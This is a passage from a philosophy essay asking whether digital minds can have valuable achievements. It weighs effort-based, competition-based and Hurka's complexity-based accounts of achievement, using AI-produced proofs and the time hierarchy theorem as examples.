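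A digital mind that is skilled from the start differs from the person with the implant, because there was no earlier, unskilled mind to enhance. Forsberg and Skelton consider a referee's suggestion that raw talent may be part of who a person is, whereas an enhanced capacity is not. They object that it is hard to know what is part of a person in this sense. But if any ability is part of who an agent is, the abilities a mind has from its first moment plausibly are. Its built-in skill is more like Messi's talent than Nigel's enhancement, and there is as much reason to think that it contributes to the mind's achievements.

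### Whether machine training counts as practice

A digital mind may also have earned its skill, if its training was a kind of practice. When developers train a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers, the system attempts many problems, and the results change how it handles later ones. A violinist improves in much the same way, and she doesn't choose how each attempt changes her brain either. The practice can still be the mind's own if developers select the problems, just as a child's practice is her own when teachers select the exercises. It also doesn't matter much if the mind remembers none of its training, since an adult who has forgotten her first violin lessons still learned from them.

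On the other hand, people normally practice in order to improve. If a machine stimulates a patient's muscles until they grow stronger, the patient hasn't exercised. A system in training might be equally passive, with no idea that it is learning and no control over how hard it tries. There may also be no mind at the start of training. If one appears only partway through, the earlier training was part of how it came to exist, and it can't take credit for that any more than a person can take credit for the evolution of the human brain.

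These considerations count against early training more than against later learning. The clearest case of practice would be a mind that already exists, notices that it is weak at geometry, and works through exercises it has chosen until it improves. Engineers would still have built its learning mechanism, so they might deserve some of the credit. Forsberg and Skelton discuss a case in which engineers redesign a swimmer's body with fins, and suggest that her new speed may be an achievement of the whole group. They add that ordinary athletes also share credit with coaches and nutritionists, which doesn't make winning a race worthless to the athlete.

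Copying complicates the matter further. Suppose a mind practises mathematics for what it experiences as ten years and then makes a thousand copies of itself, each of which has the skill and seems to remember acquiring it. If the practice counted in full for every copy, ten years of work would yield ten thousand years' worth of value. It is more plausible to count the practice once, because the copies share a single past in which it took place only once. This holds even if, as a copy might object, each copy is as much a continuation of the original mind as anyone is of her younger self. The skill can then be treated as built in for the copies, which can still gain by using it near its limit.

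## Difficulty measured against other agents

Accounts based only on how hard an achiever tried, or how near she came to her own limit, do not easily explain why great footballers achieve more than weekend players. Von Kriegstein makes this objection to Bradford using the example of Lionel Messi. Messi regularly does more difficult things in football than von Kriegstein does in his recreational league, and what Messi does is more of an achievement, apparently because it is more difficult. But it need not be more difficult *for Messi*. Von Kriegstein supposes that he tries as hard as Messi does, which is plausible because he could hardly get through the three full matches a week that Messi routinely plays. If difficulty is intense effort, as Bradford holds, the two men's achievements are equally difficult.

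Competence doesn't obviously explain the gap either. Von Kriegstein suspects that he is as competent at scoring three goals a year in his league as Messi is at scoring forty in Spain's top division. He concludes that how great an achievement is depends partly on how difficult the task is for people in general. If so, a digital mind could achieve a great deal by proving a theorem that is easy for it and hard for everyone else.

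### Difficulty as a low chance of success

Von Kriegstein measures this kind of difficulty by how likely people are to fail. He considers measuring it by skill instead, but rejects this because a skilled artisan quoting a high price might say that the job isn't difficult for him but will take a lot of hard work. The artisan means that he is almost sure to succeed, not that the job needs no skill, since it demands a great deal.

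Bradford argues that people who call winning the lottery "difficult" are speaking loosely. Von Kriegstein replies that one could just as well say this of people who call carrying heavy groceries difficult when they mean that it takes effort. He accepts that winning the lottery is difficult but denies that it is an achievement, because the winner doesn't bring it about competently.

The chance of succeeding at a task depends on who attempts it, and a virtuoso has an excellent chance of getting through a hard piece. Von Kriegstein therefore needs a single reference class, a group of agents against whom to measure everyone. He tentatively suggests that a task is difficult to the degree that an adult human with average capabilities would probably fail at it. He keeps agent-relative effort as a second measure because of cases like the shoelaces, where most people would succeed. He suspects that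 the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways.

Hirji objects that it is unclear what follows when an achievement has much of one kind of difficulty and little of the other. A recent amputee who runs a mile makes an enormous effort at something the average adult can do. Suppose we score her 9 out of 10 for effort and 1 for improbability, and score a gifted athlete who breaks a record without much strain 2 and 8. Adding the scores makes the two achievements equal at 10, while multiplying them puts the athlete ahead, 16 to 9. Multiplying would also give an effortless proof a score of zero, which von Kriegstein can't accept, because he thinks effortless virtuosos achieve something. Adding would give a digital mind full credit for improbability on every proof, even if it made no effort.

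Hirji's other objection concerns advantages. Von Kriegstein doesn't want to say that a rich kid does something difficult by buying an expensive car, even though the average person couldn't buy one. He suggests asking whether the average person could do it with the same money. But he can't extend this test to skill, because the average person could play like a virtuoso if she had a virtuoso's skill, and so nothing a virtuoso does would count as difficult. He therefore distinguishes internal endowments such as talent, which let people do more difficult things, from external ones such as wealth, which make things less difficult.

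Hirji tests the distinction on William and Judith Shakespeare. William's success depends on both his talent and his freedom from the oppression his sister faces. If we ignore that freedom, he gets credit for a privilege. If we instead ask how likely an average person in each poet's circumstances would be to succeed, even Judith's middling sonnets look very improbable. Injustice then seems to have made her achievement greater.

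The distinction between talent and resources is even harder to draw for a digital mind. Its processors might be like a talent, because it thinks with them, or like the rich kid's money, because someone bought them. If they are like money, we have to ask whether an average person could have found the proof with the same hardware. That person might well fail if they used the hardware as a tool, but if their brain ran on it, they would hardly be average any more.

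### The competition account

Dunkle shares Hirji's worry about combining two kinds of difficulty, and proposes a single measure instead. His account has four parts:

1. Difficulty consists in a degree of effort.
2. How difficult a task is for an agent depends on the effort that an average member of the reference class would make in carrying it out.
3. The reference class consists of the agents who are or have been engaged in similar activities, taken as they were at the time.
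4. A task is difficult if it would take the class sufficiently more effort than an average task of that kind.

On this view, an achievement's value to the achiever grows with the gap between the effort her competitors would need for the task and the effort they need for a typical one. If the average treasure-hunter spends 100 hours on a typical find and would need 600 for a particular chest, whoever finds that chest has done something difficult. Dunkle doesn't need Bradford's threshold of intensity, because he compares averages, in which unusual amounts of background effort largely cancel out. Pain that an achiever deliberately adds doesn't count toward difficulty unless her competitors commonly add it too.

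Dunkle's best evidence is artists who do important work without strain. Helga, an established painter, follows a modest daily routine. Her latest project goes more easily than usual, yet it becomes her best work and starts a new movement in painting. Bradford could again reply that the real achievement was acquiring the skill, but Dunkle compares Helga with Liam, who has become just as patient a painter and has had an identical career until this year. Only Helga produces an important work. If the sole achievement were becoming a patient painter, Liam would have achieved as much as she has.

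Helga's case shows that easy work can be a great achievement, but it doesn't show that competitors' effort makes it great. The painting's quality and originality could explain our judgement equally well. Dunkle denies that an achievement's value consists in the value of its product, but he describes Helga's painting as both excellent and hard for others to match, so we can't use the example to decide between the two explanations.

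The account also makes it unusually easy for lucky successes to count as achievements. Dunkle drops the requirement of competence, so a man who stumbles on a well-hidden treasure while following a dowsing rod has a valuable achievement. His effort with the rod adds nothing, but the find counts because it would have taken the average treasure-hunter a great deal of effort. By the same reasoning, a machine that found a valid proof by combining symbols at random could have a great achievement, provided that it counts as pursuing a goal. Dunkle's more persuasive example is a competent treasure-hunter who searches a region of the Pacific too large to cover in a lifetime and finds the wreck anyway. She was lucky, but one can credit her for searching well without giving the dowser any credit.

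An achievement can be difficult relative to other agents even if nobody is competing with the achiever. A philosopher whose book opens up a new area of inquiry does something difficult if the average philosopher would have struggled to write it. Dunkle also imagines that the sprinter Usain Bolt breaks his own 100-metre record so many times that every other athlete gives up the event. Comparing him with other runners becomes less and less relevant, until all that matters is how much effort his earlier self would have needed to match his latest time.

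### One proof and five reference classes

A recent proof shows how much an achievement's difficulty depends on which agents are used for comparison. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture dating from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant gives some terms a minus sign. The determinant is fairly quick to compute. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by the new result, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) says that the two proofs use similar-looking techniques and that Anthropic's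 gives the slightly stronger bound.

Suppose, for the sake of the example, that Claude is a digital mind and that the proof came easily to it.

The proof is as difficult as anything can be when measured against average adult humans, because they have practically no chance of finding it. They also have practically no chance of proving an ordinary theorem from a graduate textbook, so a scale based on them can't distinguish a historic proof from a routine one. A mind that produced thousands of routine proofs a day would get the highest difficulty score for all of them. Dunkle would not use this comparison class, since most adults don't do research mathematics.

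The proof is clearly a great achievement when measured against expert mathematicians, who had failed to find one for more than four decades. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Dunkle's measure has to be extended to cover this case, because if the average expert could never have found the proof, no amount of effort would have been enough. The obvious extension is to treat all such tasks as extremely difficult, but then the account can't rank them against each other, and they might be nearly all that a mind far beyond human ability does.

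Equally capable digital minds are a much stronger comparison group. If OpenAI's system is such a mind, the chance that a peer would succeed can't have been very low, though we can't tell from two releases on one day how many attempts failed first. On Dunkle's view, the proof's achievement value depends on whether it would take these minds more effort than their typical proofs. He similarly concludes that if virtuoso violinists are measured against other virtuosos, a routine performance may have no achievement value, but an exceptionally demanding one still does. So if such minds routinely settle problems of this kind, Claude's proof may be no achievement at all.

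An exact copy of Claude, given the same problem and the same time, would presumably succeed about as often as Claude. There is some evidence that a capable system can reproduce a mathematical result. After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, Anthropic's model Mythos also solved the problem. *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* recounts that Mythos sometimes found the same argument as OpenAI and sometimes a different one. If the copies nearly always succeed with little effort, the proof isn't difficult by either measure.

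Comparing the agent with its earlier versions instead of its copies can reverse the conclusion. If last year's version would have needed a thousand times the effort, the proof is again a great achievement, as Bolt's new record would be.

| Reference class | Would an average member succeed? | Verdict if the proof came easily |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult humans | No | Great achievement, but so is any research-level proof |
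| Expert mathematicians | Almost certainly not | Great achievement |
| Equally capable digital minds | Quite possibly | Modest achievement, or none if such proofs are routine for them |
| Its own exact copies | Probably | None |
| Its own earlier versions | Perhaps not | Great achievement if they would have struggled |

### Which class to choose

Von Kriegstein admits that average adult humans may not be the right comparison class. Comparing footballers with average adults ranks them sensibly, but doing the same with other creatures gives absurd results. No human can fly by flapping her arms, yet a pigeon's flight across a square is not a great achievement. A calculator can multiply four-digit numbers, which the average adult can't reliably do in her head, but a digital mind that did the same would hardly gain much from each calculation. We could instead compare each agent with average members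 of its own kind, but if digital minds were compared only with each other, most of what impresses us about their work would no longer count as achievements.

A better case for comparing Claude with mathematicians draws on Dunkle's discussion of the guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fretting fingers and became one of the great jazz players. Dunkle argues that learning to play with two fingers was a different activity from learning with four, so we shouldn't compare Reinhardt's progress directly with other guitarists'. But Reinhardt's music belongs in the same class as theirs, and Dunkle thinks it would be condescending to judge it separately because of his hand. Similarly, a digital mind may learn mathematics in its own way and still produce proofs that belong in the same class as everyone else's. However, this supports a class that includes both mathematicians and digital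 minds, rather than mathematicians alone.

It seems fairer to compare an agent only with similar competitors. Boxers fight within a weight division, and a third-grader who swims a thousand metres competes with other third-graders rather than with Michael Phelps. But if fairness means removing every advantage, the class must keep narrowing until all its members share the agent's speed, knowledge and talent. They are then in effect her copies, and would need the same effort she does. At that point the competition account no longer differs from agent-relative accounts, and effortless virtuosity again no longer counts as difficult.

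Dunkle is inclined to say that a virtuoso's performance may involve several achievements, one for each relevant class. This works well for praise. We can say without contradiction that Claude's proof was astonishing by human standards and ordinary by those of Claude's peers, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. It works less well for welfare, the subject of Dunkle's account. If the proof is good for Claude, there should be some fact about how good it is. Adding up the benefits from every class would make the total depend on how many classes we listed, and averaging them would require a reason to give each class a particular weight.

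Any comparative measure of difficulty also makes how much an achievement benefits someone depend on agents who may have nothing to do with her. Suppose two mathematicians in distant galaxies live exactly similar lives and prove the same theorem with the same effort. The first mathematician's competitors are mediocre, and the second's are brilliant. On Dunkle's account, the first has gained more from her proof, although neither will ever meet her competitors or learn how good they are. A defender might answer that friendship also depends on other people, but a friend is part of one's life, and these competitors are not.

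Comparisons with other agents more plausibly measure how *impressive* an achievement is. People have good reasons to care about impressiveness when they award prizes, choose teams or decide whom to learn from, and they can choose the comparison class that suits the purpose. Messi obviously does more impressive things than the amateur, but it is much less obvious that each goal does him more good because other players would have missed. The intuition that he gains more welfare may also come partly from his great skill, which he would have even if everyone else were as good.

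Dunkle could appeal to Bradford's utopia, where people need nothing and still look for challenges. He thinks they would want to compete with one another and with their past selves rather than make an effort for its own sake. He may be right, but people who enjoy competing also like improving, finding out what they can do and having company, so their choice doesn't show which of these makes success good for them.

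### Whether capable machines lower the value of human achievements

If an achievement's value depends on how much effort it would take a class of agents on average, digital minds could reduce the value of human work by joining that class. Suppose a hard theorem would take each of 1,000 mathematicians 5,000 units of effort and a typical one would take 500, a gap of 4,500. Now add 99,000 digital minds that need only 50 units for either theorem, and assume that one scale can measure everyone's effort. The class would then need an average of 99.5 units for the hard theorem and 54.5 for a typical one, so the gap shrinks to 45. A mathematician who proves the hard theorem with the same effort as before now gets a hundredth of the credit, and a company could reduce it further by running more copies of the digital minds.

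If we read Dunkle as counting only agents who had done such work by the time of a proof, proofs from before the machines arrived would still count as difficult. He also describes the comparison as one between actual persons, so he could exclude machines that aren't persons. But it would be hard to exclude a digital mind on that ground if it has a welfare and pursues its own goals. The better conclusion is that how much a mathematician benefits from her proof doesn't depend on how many copies of such a mind someone runs in a data centre.

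The Go champion Lee Sedol seems to have felt otherwise. He retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, and explained that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He may also have had political reasons for retiring. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan sets aside Lee's actual motives, asks whether the complaint is justified, and distinguishes three versions of it.

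The most direct version of Lee's complaint is that no human can ever again be the greatest Go player of all time. Karlan accepts that this is a loss but thinks it is small. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, being the best of them would be worth very little. If two superb players played a long series of games and one always won by the slimmest margin, nearly all the value would lie in the games rather than in the winner's rank. Both examples count against Dunkle's account as well as Lee's complaint, since they suggest that the quality of the play matters much more than how it compares with other players' play.

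Karlan also argues that AlphaGo doesn't belong in the comparison. A fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt, but being the fastest human sprinter is no less of an achievement for that. AlphaGo probably lacks the beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons, and Go was never difficult for it in any obvious sense. This reply is convincing about jets, but less so if the winner is a digital mind that understands the game and wants to win.

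Karlan has another argument that applies even if machines have minds. Suppose we met aliens who could exercise a rational will just as humans do. Developing a rational will would be no less valuable for humans, because perfectionists value capacities that are central to human nature, whether or not other beings share them. The same holds if the other beings are digital and much better at Go. This argument requires the value of achievement to come from exercising one's capacities rather than from outdoing others.

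Another worry is that AI will make human achievements too easy, for instance by training Go players so well that today's best play looks childish by comparison. Karlan replies that most human skills are far from their ceiling, so better-trained people will attempt harder things. Chess supports this reply. Engines have beaten every human for decades, yet the game is more popular than ever. Players have adopted new openings from the engines, and many have taken up faster forms of chess that test them in new ways.

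Karlan takes most seriously the possibility that people will stop doing the activities altogether. Some may lose heart, as Lee did, and others may lose their funding. Before AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, working out how a protein folds took skill and ingenuity, and universities paid people to do it because the results were useful. Someone could still learn the skill for its own sake, but a biology department now has little reason to pay her salary. Karlan expects the losses to fall unevenly, because reaching a high level usually takes years of expensive training, and people who are already well off will more easily get that training and the best AI tools.

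Mathematics gives an early example of such displacement. Shortly before Aaronson wrote about VP ≠ VNP, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It takes time proportional to the size of the problem and doesn't use randomness. Researchers had sought such a method for decades, and Aaronson mentions that his wife spent about two years on the problem. Khanna and his colleagues credit an AI system with the main ideas and say they checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. The system's success doesn't make her two years of thought less valuable as an exercise of reason, but she can no longer be the first to solve the problem.

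## Achievement as the carrying out of complex plans

Thomas Hurka holds that an achievement is more valuable when its goal covers more of the world and when the agent reaches more subordinate goals on the way to it. Its value does not depend on how hard the agent tried or how well anyone else would have done. So a digital mind that carried out an intricate plan without strain could have achieved something great. Shulman and Bostrom rely on this account when they suggest that digital minds could be "super-achievers".

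### Counting the goals in a plan

Hurka set out the account in his book *Perfectionism* (1993). Shulman and Bostrom cite a later version from Hurka's half of *Games and the Good* (2006), a two-part paper by Hurka and Tasioulas. In the other half, Tasioulas argues that play, rather than achievement, is the main good internal to games.

Hurka treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. Someone who knows something has a belief that matches the world, while someone who achieves something has made the world match her intention, and in neither case is the match due to luck. He thinks the best knowledge has a wide subject matter and explains many other things, so knowing a scientific law is better than knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach. He applies two similar tests to goals.

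One test is extent, which is greater when a goal covers more time, more places or more objects, especially more people. In a lecture that updates the account, Hurka (2024) gives as examples having an aim for one's whole life, continuing a tradition and leading a country. A goal with great extent doesn't always need a complicated plan, since a member of parliament can affect a whole society for decades by casting one vote.

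The other test is how many goals the agent organises under the main one. Arranging goals as means to further goals takes practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do and how to do it. Under Hurka's simple counting rule, each achieved goal gets one unit of value, plus one unit for every other goal the agent achieved as a means to it.

Suppose the mathematician can prove her theorem in two ways. In the first, she splits the problem into six cases and checks each one directly. In the second, she derives the theorem from two intermediate results, and each of those from two calculations. Both plans contain seven goals, but the second has three layers rather than two.

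| Seven goals | Lowest layer | Middle layer | Top goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated results | 7 × 1 | none | none | 7 |
| Six cases, one theorem | 6 × 1 | none | 7 | 13 |
| Four calculations, two lemmas, one theorem | 4 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 7 | 17 |

Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers. He adds that precise goals are worth more than vague ones, and varied means more than repetitive ones. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but they are all essentially the same, so they add little value.

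Hurka also thinks this kind of complexity makes a plan difficult. A plan with more parts can fail in more places, and the agent has to keep track of where she is in it. If the parts are varied, she also needs more skills. He calls this difficulty objective because it depends on the goals rather than the agent's abilities.

Both planning and success matter on this account. If the mathematician proves both lemmas but the last step fails, she gets nothing for the theorem under the 2006 version but keeps the other 10 units. Under the 2024 version, she gets half credit for a competent attempt, which brings her to 13.5. The account partly answers von Kriegstein's objection, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), that perfectionists can't explain why success is better than an equally well-planned failure, but only by treating success as valuable in addition to the exercise of practical reason.

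### The argument for digital super-achievers

Shulman and Bostrom discuss achievement in a single paragraph, as one of several objective-list goods that could take extreme forms in digital minds. They take from Hurka and Tasioulas the view that the value of an achievement reflects how far it results from exercising practical reason. On this view, the best achievements meet challenging goals through hierarchical plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. They say we can easily conceive of digital super-achievers that pursue ever more elaborate projects "without being constrained by flagging motivation or drifting attention".

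The inference needs some premises that they leave unstated. It can be set out as follows:

1. Achievement is good for the achiever.
2. An achievement is better, other things being equal, the more elaborate the plan through which the agent reaches a challenging goal.
3. Flagging motivation and drifting attention limit how elaborate a plan people can carry out.
4. Digital minds could be free of these limits.
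5. So digital minds could carry out more elaborate plans than people can, and could have better achievements.

The first premise comes from objective-list theories, not from Hurka. Von Kriegstein notes that Hurka has repeatedly argued against using the concept of what is good *for* someone. The second premise is Hurka's account, which he supports by saying that long-range, many-layered plans exercise rational powers that other animals lack. If that is why human plans are better than those of other animals, there is no obvious reason for the scale to stop with us. A mind whose plans went as far beyond ours as ours go beyond those of other animals would have better achievements for the same reason.

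Some arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose a plan has 1,023 goals, all of them essential, and an agent reaches each one 99 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts. If the agent reaches each goal 99.99 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about nine times in ten. Lapses that hardly matter in a short plan will therefore usually ruin a long one, and a mind that never lost concentration would have a large advantage. But it would also need to understand the problems it faced, because a tireless mind that misunderstood one in a hundred would still almost always fail.

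The conclusion is only that such achievements are possible. It concerns how good they could be, not how efficiently digital minds would use resources to produce them.

### What steady attention adds and removes

On Hurka's account, steady motivation helps an agent carry out larger plans and keep to one aim for a long time. He imagines someone who spends four periods working through the seven-goal, three-layer plan, pursuing one goal from each layer at any moment. If we counted only the goals she was pursuing at the time, each period would score 6, for a total of 24. She would score the same if she adopted a new ultimate aim in every period. Hurka thinks unity over time should add to the score, so he counts every goal that serves the aim at any time. Each period then scores 17, for a total of 68.

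This measure rewards a digital mind that stays with one project for decades. But if the score accumulates over time, an agent that takes eight periods to carry out a plan scores twice as much as one that takes four to carry out the same plan, and a mind that finishes in a second scores hardly anything. Counting the plan once, however long it takes, avoids this result and still lets us count all the goals that served it.

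Accounts based on effort treat steady attention differently. Suppose the mathematician spends 100 units of effort on her proof, 60 on the mathematics and 40 on keeping herself working. A digital mind with no temptation to stop carries out the same plan with 60 units. On Hurka's account, both proofs score 17. On Keller's, the mathematician gains more if the effort of resisting temptation counts as productive. Von Kriegstein treats resisting temptation as an extra task, so on his view the digital mind avoids only that task and can still make a great effort at the mathematics.

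Bradford's account could have a more drastic result, depending on what it means to exercise the will. Von Kriegstein describes the will in her theory as a capacity to implement choices through perseverance. On that description, a mind whose motivation never flags might seem to exercise its will excellently, since it carries out its choices perfectly. But Bradford identifies exercising the will with intense effort, which a mind that can't lose heart may never need. If so, it gets no achievement value from even the most elaborate project, because its constant motivation makes the project easy to finish.

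The argument therefore depends on what "challenging" means in the second premise. If a challenging goal is one that takes a complex plan, it remains just as challenging without fatigue and distraction. But if it is one that takes a struggle, removing them makes the goal less challenging, and the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

Hurka argues against relying on effort alone. Skill lets people do the same things with less effort or more complex things with the same effort, but he says that on Bradford's account neither makes what they do more valuable. The account implies that a virtuoso violinist would do better to give up the violin and struggle with something new, then give that up too once she had mastered it. We can apply the same reasoning to a digital mind's attention. If only effort mattered, an engineer who cured a mind of distraction would make its achievements less valuable,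 and one who made it easily bored would benefit it. That is hard to accept, even for someone who admires people for overcoming boredom.

Hurka also allows that a simple success may have value because it took great effort, as when a disabled person ties a shoelace. On such a mixed view, a tireless mind's achievements gain value from the complexity of its plans but lose some because the plans are easy for it to carry out. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much each factor counts, which neither Hurka nor Shulman and Bostrom specify.

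### Complex but easy: talking in one's native language

Bradford's main argument against measuring achievement by complexity is that talking in one's native language is complex but not an achievement. A speaker chooses and orders words while following the other person and adjusting to what they say, all within moments, and most people do this without effort. If Bradford is right that complexity counts only when it makes an activity effortful, then a digital mind gains no achievement value from carrying out vast plans that come to it as naturally as talking comes to us.

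Hurka replies that having a conversation *is* an achievement, and even a significant one. It doesn't normally make one person's life better than another's, because almost everyone can do it. But it is still good, just as pleasure would still be good if every life contained the same minimum of it. He adds that some conversations are greater achievements than others. Characters in a Henry James novel convey precise information indirectly, in ways that spare each other's feelings, while other people clumsily talk past each other.

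The comparison with pleasure explains why nobody congratulates an adult on speaking, but it is a less convincing reason to think that each chat about the weather is a significant achievement. Hurka also says that speaking a language with a more complex structure is a greater achievement. Yet a child who grows up with such a language speaks it as easily as other children speak theirs, and it seems odd that its grammar should make her life go better.

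A defender of the complexity view can also reply that Hurka's rule counts goals, and a native speaker doesn't aim at each verb ending as a means to finishing her sentence. The grammar is complex, but hardly any of it is part of her plan. An ordinary chat therefore gets a low score, while a tactful conversation gets a higher one because the speaker is pursuing several aims together. This reply handles Bradford's example without appealing to effort. It also makes the score depend on how much of an activity the agent has to plan, which can differ greatly between a person and a digital mind.

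### A thousand steps or one

A learner driver pulling away from the kerb aims separately at checking the mirror, pressing the clutch, finding the gear and releasing the brake. An experienced driver makes the same movements but aims only at pulling away, so the learner has more goals.

Suppose the mathematician's theorem depends on a thousand smaller results. She has to aim at each in turn, and each directly serves the theorem. By Hurka's rule she scores 1,000 for the smaller results and 1,001 for the theorem, a total of 2,001. A much larger mind takes in the whole argument at once and aims only at the theorem, so it scores 1. An agent's abilities affect which goals it needs, so Hurka's measure is not independent of those abilities, as it was supposed to be. Complexity is therefore relative to the agent, much as effort is, and the more capable mind again gets less credit for the same proof.

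We could count the steps in the proof instead of the prover's goals. Both provers would then score 2,001. But this also makes every native speaker's grammar count, and it leaves no clear place to stop, because each step consists of writing symbols and each symbol of several strokes. Hurka faces a similar problem in counting how many truths someone knows. He suggests sorting truths into a finite number of kinds, with additional truths of the same kind adding little or nothing, and he admits that the sorting reflects a judgement about value rather than a division in nature. If we sort goals in the same way, we have to judge which steps are worth counting before we can use the count to measure the achievement's value.

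Hurka's account can also credit the larger mind in another way, because he thinks it is valuable in itself to grasp a complex whole as a single unit and then bring it about as a unit. A skilled musician can hear a melody once and play it back, while someone less musical follows each transition but can't reproduce the whole. A chess master sees a position as one pattern of threats and weaknesses. The digital mind that sees a thousand steps as one would have this ability to an extraordinary degree, so it could make up for having fewer goals by holding more in mind.

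This seems right about chess masters, who don't achieve less just because they have fewer things to work out. But Hurka doesn't say how much a single act of comprehension is worth compared with a thousand separate goals. If the single act is worth less, the mind could achieve more by breaking its plan into small pieces it doesn't need. We could refuse to count unnecessary goals, as von Kriegstein refuses to count wasted effort, but then a mind that understood more would still score lower.

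Elegant work creates a related difficulty. A proof that reaches the theorem through one brilliant lemma contains two goals and scores 3, while the plan with two lemmas and four calculations scores 17. The blogger who admired his friend's short solutions would rank the shorter proof higher. Hurka agrees that simplicity and efficiency seem valuable, and he suggests giving extra credit when one means serves several goals, as when a remark in Henry James both informs and avoids giving offence. That would reward a lemma that proved two theorems, but not one that gave a short proof of a single theorem. He leaves open how to value both complexity and elegance.

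### Whether deeper plans add value without limit

Shulman and Bostrom write of "ever-more elaborate projects", so it matters whether each additional layer of planning makes an achievement better. In the three-layer proof, every goal above the lowest layer has two goals directly beneath it. A plan that follows this pattern for *d* layers contains 2ᵈ − 1 goals, and Hurka's rule gives it (*d* − 1) × 2ᵈ + 1 units.

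| Layers | Goals | Units | Average units per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 49 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,217 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19,922,945 | 19.0 |

On a literal reading, the twenty-layer plan is more than a million times as valuable as the mathematician's proof. That is very hard to believe, and Hurka rejects a similar result about knowledge. If the value of knowing a truth rose in proportion to how much of the world it covered, knowing a scientific law would be better than knowing a particular fact by an implausible amount. He concludes that the value of extent must grow more and more slowly and have an upper bound. He doesn't say the same about layers of planning, but the reason for a bound seems just as strong there.

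A bound on the value of a plan would greatly weaken the case for super-achievers. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan with *n* units is worth 100*n* ÷ (*n* + 100), which can never reach 100. The three-layer proof is then worth about 14.5, the ten-layer plan about 98.9 and the twenty-layer plan almost exactly 100. The last ten layers add over a million goals but hardly any value. If the best human careers already contain thousands of connected goals, a digital mind's achievements could be only slightly more valuable.

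How much room remains depends on where the bound lies and on how many goals a human can organise alone. People carry out their largest projects in groups. Hurka mentions the immensely complex work of confirming that the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, exists. No single physicist planned all of it. A digital mind might hold a plan of that size by itself, so the whole hierarchy of goals would be its own. An individual human's achievements could then lie well below the bound even if humanity's joint projects came close to it.

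The requirement of variety also limits how much value deeper plans can add. Half the goals in the twenty-layer plan are in its lowest layer, and if those half a million goals are all similar calculations, they resemble the assembly-line worker's movements. To keep adding value, a mind has to find new kinds of sub-goal as well as more sub-goals, and unfailing attention isn't enough to find new kinds.

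A limit on each achievement would still allow a mind to have a great many. Hurka assesses a life by both the number and the significance of its achievements. He also rejects Bradford's threshold, because it implies that a large number of successes just below it are worth less together than a single one just above. On his view, even small and easy successes add up, so a fast digital mind could gain a great deal by completing an enormous number of projects. But he allows the value of additional knowledge of the same kind to shrink towards zero. If achievements follow the same pattern, the billionth proof of a familiar kind adds almost nothing, and a tireless mind with only a few kinds of project would soon gain very little from starting another.

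## Choosing goals that are hard enough for a very capable mind

A mind that finds its usual work easy can attempt something harder. Forsberg and Skelton make a similar point about enhanced people. By von Kriegstein's formula, a mind with a thousand times the mathematician's capacity could match her percentage effort by taking on a 5,000,000-unit goal. If such goals are always available, a mind that finds everything easy has aimed too low. But for this reply to work, reaching those goals must also still be good for the mind when it has made them hard on purpose or when nobody needs the result.

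### Whether hard enough goals exist

Mathematics guarantees an endless supply of harder problems. In 1965 the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. Roughly, whatever limit we set on computing time, there are problems that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve with substantially more time. A "problem" here is an endless family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each whole number is prime, and the time limit grows with the length of the question. If the limit is *n*² steps for a question *n* symbols long, a program gets 100 steps for a question of 10 symbols and 10,000 steps for one of 100.

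The proof constructs a problem that no program within the limit can solve. Suppose each question is the text of a program, and the right answer is the opposite of what that program would answer within *n*² steps when given its own text. (If it wouldn't finish in time, the right answer is "no".) Any program that keeps to the limit gets the question about itself wrong. A slower program can answer every question correctly by simulating each program for *n*² steps and reversing its answer. The simulation requires some bookkeeping, so this takes more than *n*² steps, but *n*³ is enough for long questions. The same construction works for a limit of *n*³ steps, or any higher power of *n*, so there would be harder solvable problems even for an enormously powerful mind.

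Few people would want the answers to questions made up this way. A faster mind could instead take on larger cases of a problem that people do care about. Suppose it has to find which of *n* parcels together weigh exactly one tonne, and it tries every selection. Each extra parcel doubles the number of selections, so *n* parcels take about 2ⁿ steps. A mind that became a million times faster could handle only about 20 more parcels in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the number of steps by about a million.

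| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest size with a trillion steps | Largest size with a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| *n*³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 |
| *n*! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*) | 14 | 19 |

On problems like the parcel problem, a mind can use as large a share of its capacity as the mathematician does and produce a result only slightly better than hers. Von Kriegstein's measure would give the two equal credit for effort, but someone who cares about the product would notice that the mind did a million times as much work for only 20 more parcels.

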